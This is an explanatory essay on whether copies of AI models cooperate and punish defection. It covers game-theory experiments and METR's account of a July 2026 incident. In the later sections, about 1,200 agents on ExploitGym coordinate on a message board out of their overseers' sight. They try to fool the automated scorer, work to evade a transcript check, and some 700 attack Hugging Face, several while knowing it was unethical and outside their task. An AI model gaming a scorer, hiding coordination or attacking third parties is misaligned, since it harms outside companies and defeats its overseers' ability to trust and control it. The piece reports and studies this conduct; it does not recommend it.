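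A Q-learning program has a separate table entry for each situation, so a punishment it no longer uses stays unchanged. A neural network, however, uses the same weights in ordinary rounds and after a defection. Thousands of updates that favour contributing in ordinary rounds could therefore make the network more likely to contribute after a defection instead of punishing it. The copies would seem as cooperative as before, but a copy that tried defecting would now gain from it, and training each copy on its own rewards would reinforce the defection.

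False alarms give copies practice at punishing. Ten copies on the five-round plan spend about 30% of their time in punishment even if none of them defects, which keeps examples of punishment in the training data. More accurate monitoring would reduce the losses from false alarms, but it would also give copies less practice at punishing.

Practice preserves the threat of punishment only if the reward favours carrying it out. When all ten copies hold back as punishment, each copy's own reward favours holding back too, but the group's total is higher if they contribute. Training on the total therefore teaches copies to stop punishing. This does no harm while they all pursue the total, but it leaves them without a defence if a client later gives one a different goal.

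An operator can also deliberately give copies practice in responding to defection, by including defectors in training or by starting some games just after a defection. Piche and colleagues similarly had the current model play some of its games against older versions of itself. In a game about dividing several kinds of items, average reward was 111 with the older opponents. Without them it was 83, about the same as for greedy play. In the other two games, removing the older opponents made little difference. Every run that used them without Advantage Alignment's extra term ended in greedy play. The experiment didn't measure whether a particular punishment had faded, so it is only indirect evidence that copies need to keep meeting defectors to remain able to deter them.

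## What have experiments and incidents with AI systems shown?

Training can teach copies with shared weights to contribute or to hold back, so we have to observe trained models to learn which they do. Researchers have tested them in public goods games and one-round dilemmas. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI cooperated for several days without permission. That incident involved far more copies than the experiments, but its causes are harder to isolate.

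### Four copies that see only a total

In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. Each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and was split equally among the players. After each round, each player was shown the total contributed and its own gain.

Each model played under two conditions. In one, its prompt said that it was playing "another AI agent". In the other, the prompt said that it was playing itself, so GPT-4o's prompt named GPT-4o as the other player. Some prompts also told the model to put collective welfare first, some told it to put its own payoff first, and some gave it no goal.

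In the third of their studies, four real copies of one model played each other with the same prompt. A point that one copy contributed returned 0.4 to each of the four, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. If one copy kept all its points while the rest gave everything, the total fell from 40 to 30. The other three could then work out that somebody had held back, but not who. Long and Teplica ran 50 games for each model, goal and condition. Naming the model had these effects on contributions:

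| Model | Collective goal | No goal | Selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to about 2.5 points more | More in the first half | No significant effect |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Up to 1.5 points more | No significant effect | Less, with earlier defection |
| Qwen3 | More in the first five rounds | No significant effect | Up to 2.5 points more |
| GPT-4o | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

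If knowing they were playing themselves made any difference, copies usually gave more. Selfish copies of Llama 4 were an exception and gave less.

The first two studies relied on deception. Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 with Qwen3, but the prompts in the named condition told each model that it was playing itself. With only two players, each could also subtract its own contribution from the total and learn exactly what the other had done. The researchers ran 100 games for each pairing of goals and each condition. When both players had the same goal, naming the model changed its average contribution by these amounts, from the lowest to the highest of the four models:

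| Goal of both players | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | −2.8 to −0.4 | −0.5 to +0.4 |
| None | +0.1 to +0.5 | −0.4 to +0.3 |
| Selfish | +2.0 to +3.3 | −0.6 to +0.5 |

For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's name in every round and no longer asked for reasons. Most of the effect disappeared. In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 had sometimes commented on the repeated reminders of the opponent's name and speculated about what they meant. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from the reminders.

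The increase among selfish players in the first study may also have a simpler cause, a missing instruction. In the paper's main text, both versions of the selfish prompt tell the model to maximise its own payoff, but in the appendix, the version that names the model leaves this instruction out. If the appendix shows the prompts the models received, they may have given more because they were not told to be selfish. The second study's prompts include the instruction in both versions, and the increase there is close to zero.

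The drop among players with a collective goal is harder to explain. A player that wants the highest total should contribute everything, whoever its opponent is. A selfish player that reasons evidentially should, if anything, become more generous when it learns that its opponent is a copy. In the two-player game, contributing is worthwhile for such a player once the correlation ρ reaches 0.25. Long and Teplica suggest that models may have been wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

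Claude Sonnet 4 contributed less when the prompt falsely said that its one opponent was a copy of itself, but more when it actually played against three copies. The studies differed in whether the prompt was true, the number of players, and how much a player lost by contributing, so they can't show what reversed the effect.

These studies also provide little evidence about punishment. In the first study, three of the four models changed their first-round contributions by 2 to 3 points when the prompt named them, before anyone had defected. All the models knew that the game would last 20 rounds, which undermines threats among selfish players just as a known restart schedule does. Contributions fell in many games, but a model might give less because it is punishing the others or because it is copying them. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to plant a defection and compare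 the later rounds with those of games without one.

### Telling a model how alike the players are

A shared name only vaguely indicates how alike two players' decisions will be. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) instead told nine models how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, as a percentage from 0% to 100%. The models played a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, with each payoff 1 point higher than in the earlier two-copy game. Each prompt also said that both players were independently trying to maximise their own points. Since there was only one round, neither player could punish the other.

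When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a similarity score, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The other three behaved differently:

- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. It tended to reason, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over the other player's choice.
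- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never at 100%.
- GPT-4o chose both actions often at every level.

Evidential reasoning can explain the majority's behaviour, although the threshold for cooperating depends on how a model interprets the similarity score. If the score is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is the better choice above 50%. If the other player otherwise does the opposite of what the model does, the threshold is 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the first much more often.

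The models also responded to the size of the benefit. When the researchers made a partner's cooperation more valuable, so that the threshold under the first assumption fell to 20% or lower, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 nearly always cooperated once similarity reached 10% to 30%. According to another model's classification, the players' reasoning commonly appealed to their own payoff and seldom to the welfare of both. At least in this game, several current models therefore cooperate with a similar player because they expect to benefit themselves. However, each result rests on only ten answers per setting, and a model's written reasoning may not be what determines its choice.

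It is unclear how far this extends to large groups. Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation became much harder with more than two players. Their theory gives the same 50% threshold for their three-player public goods game, so it doesn't explain the difference.

The models were also poor at judging whether a similarity score was informative. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores even when the prompt said they came from coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly ignored such scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random score was 100%. An agent that can make up a high score could therefore exploit these models.

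Models tended to overestimate their similarity when they had to judge it themselves. Kundu and colleagues had five models answer a difficult exam, on which they often disagreed. When similarity scores were based on how often their answers matched, the models earned an average of 1.02 in the dilemma, where mutual defection pays 1 and mutual cooperation pays 2. In another version, each model read the others' answers and explanations and estimated the similarity. These estimates were much higher than the scores based on matching answers, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

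Kundu and colleagues cite a related finding by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) that cooperation depends on whether a model expects the other player to reason to the same conclusion, rather than on whether the two are the same model. This could help explain why a model's name had inconsistent effects in Long and Teplica's games.

### Agents that can pay to punish

In both of these experiments, players could at most respond to defection by holding back themselves. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let players punish individuals. Seven agents running the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent first chose one of two groups, only one of which let members reward and punish each other. Each agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pool, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally.

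The agents saw every individual contribution, not just the total. In the group with sanctions, a member could then spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The agents' labels changed every round, so an agent could punish a free-rider immediately but couldn't recognise it in later rounds.

A few tokens spent on punishment could deter free-riding in this game. In a group of seven, an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens ends up about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18. This could deter even an agent that doesn't care about later rounds, because the punishment comes in the same round. But each of the six would prefer to leave the punishing to the others.

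The models differed widely in how much they contributed:

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Free-riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 |
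| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 |
| People | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 |

"Free-riders" here are players that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

The last row comes from the 2006 experiment with people, by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, that the game is based on. People's contributions to public goods usually decline over repeated rounds, but in that experiment people increasingly moved to the group with sanctions, and they punished more often than they rewarded. The Llama-3.3-70B agents contributed as much as people did but hardly ever punished.

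This doesn't prove that the threat of punishment was irrelevant, because agents seldom need to carry out a threat that works. The behavior of GPT-4o-mini's agents is better evidence that the threat was irrelevant. They chose the group without sanctions about 41% of the time but contributed at least 15 tokens in 83% of all their decisions, so they must often have contributed that much where nobody could punish them. More punishment also didn't always help. In the single run of o3-mini at high effort, which had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards, the average payoff was 37 tokens a round, below the 40 that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues calculate for a group in which nobody contributes.

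The researchers who ran the sanctioning game contrast reasoning models, which free-rode, with conventional models, which cooperated. They think reasoning led models such as o1-mini to pursue their own payoff. But the models differed in many other ways, and all date from early 2025 or before. In 2026, Kundu and colleagues reported a broadly similar pattern in newer models, nearly all of which defected unless they had a similarity score. However, their prompts told the models to maximise their own points, whereas the prompts in the sanctioning game set no goal. Liu and colleagues compared models at different stages of training and also found that they contributed less after later training.

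None of these three experiments changes only what the players can see. Comparing the four-copy game with the sanctioning game won't isolate the effect of monitoring, because the games also differ in their models, prompts, group sizes and available punishments.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found ways to communicate on a message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A researcher from Redwood Research took part in the investigation.

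The agents had different tasks, but many shared the problem that their task was impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents divided the work among themselves. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE[big], organised several large projects. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face and assigned participants to separate parts.

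Identical tasks made cooperation easier. When PHASEONE[big] arrived with the same task as the agent that had started the board, that agent gave it all its notes because PHASEONE[big] had more budget left. Elsewhere, agents formed teams with what they called their exact duplicates. Agents that weren't duplicates also cooperated, even when they ran different models. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran an internal OpenAI research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

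The agents also seemed to think alike. They often understood messages that were too short for METR's researchers to understand, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents apparently invented the same kind of personal mailbox independently, about five hours apart.

The agents also made similar mistakes. After reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, agents on the board came to believe that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way. Hundreds of them worked for days to get around this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented. Independent errors would tend to cancel out in a group that size, but this one spread to most of the group's work.

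### Runs sacrificed for the group

Sharing a discovery on the board took little effort, and an agent could benefit from what others built on it, so sharing could serve the agent's own interest and wasn't a social dilemma. But some agents took risks for the group by volunteering for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks if anything went wrong. METR saw several break or end their own runs while giving the others useful information.

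Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In one message, a recruiter argued that the recipient had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others. If that was true, the agent gave up little by volunteering, since it expected to fail anyway. METR says the agents were wrong about the scorer, so they may have given up more than they thought.

Some agents also prepared experiments that would send information to the board only after their own runs had ended. One described this as altruistic, because it would never see the result. It had no later rounds, so its discount factor was in effect zero and the threat of punishment can't explain what it did.

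The agent that first proposed such experiments later prepared a more ambitious one, but deleted it minutes before submitting. The agent had estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling the agent's own task, and judged the likely benefit too small to justify the risk.

METR also found a few cases in which agents traded help on explicit terms. In one, an agent offered to keep a process running for another if the other did the same, and the other confirmed that it had. This is conditional cooperation, but METR presents these trades as rare.

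### How the agents checked on each other

The board let agents see much more than a total. Messages carried names, and METR found that a name usually referred to the same agent throughout. Everyone could read the board, so it worked partly like public monitoring. But an agent often couldn't confirm that another had done what it claimed in its messages.

The agents developed rules for shared resources. An agent could own a file that only it was allowed to change, and others could announce a hold or veto a proposed action. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate considered whether to break the ownership rule, looked at how others had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

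Other agents broke the rules or followed them only in form. One proposed a risky action and allowed 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold, and wrote in its reasoning that it should restore the work quickly and post a veto. METR does not mention any penalty for the agents at fault in these two cases. A third agent noticed that many others were ignoring a hold but decided to keep obeying it. If it had followed grim trigger or any other rule that copies defection, it would have stopped obeying the hold too.

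The agents began to verify identities only late in the incident. On 13 July, five days after the board began, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, so that others could check that two messages came from the same sender. At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages in all, less than 1% of the board's messages (not counting files). At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature would not have been evidence of the sender's model, instructions or honesty.

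Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. At least one refused, after reasoning that another agent's uploads were malicious. Others recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

### Why did they cooperate?

The threat of punishment for defecting explains little of this cooperation. Agents made sacrifices when nobody could reward or punish them afterwards, and METR mentions no penalty for agents that broke rules. Cooperation also began before any agent could have built a reputation. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, and by 8 July newly launched agents had created others. The main board had over 50 active agents within a few hours. The risk of losing the group's help may still have influenced some agents, especially those that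 traded favours, but METR's evidence doesn't isolate that effect.

A shared aim explains more, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. The agents therefore had reason to pool what they knew. Such an aim is weaker than a shared final goal, since each agent still had its own score. The agent that deleted its experiment shows that an agent's own score could conflict with the shared aim.

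Agents may also have been following instructions, treating requests and assignments from others on the board like requests from a user. An OpenAI researcher told METR that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Such training could lead agents to defer to a coordinator without any calculation about future rounds.

Imitation probably played a part too. Participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them confirmed that the first method worked. Part of that rise could be a sensible response to the confirmation, but copies with the same policy that read the same messages would also tend to make the same decision at about the same time. METR's report can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that shared weights were essential, since GPT-5.6 Sol's agents took part as well.

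We also can't infer from the report how often agents cooperate in general, because METR studied only agents that had used the board, about 1,200 out of tens of thousands. Some of the rest may never have found it, and others may have found it and ignored it.

METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand transcripts, most extremely long. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models under investigation. METR warns that its AI analysts made mistakes, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. METR is also unsure how much the coordination helped, since the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period it studied.

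OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the incident had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May 2026, and METR notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. A later group of agents rediscovered the July board and adopted its practice of signing messages. These repeated cases make it less likely that the cooperation was a one-off accident, but they don't show what caused it.

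An experiment could test the explanations separately by giving agents conflicting aims, hiding the coordinator's messages, or planting an agent that takes help without giving any. METR couldn't run such tests on the main model because it lacked access. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model after the incident and ended its own researchers' access too.
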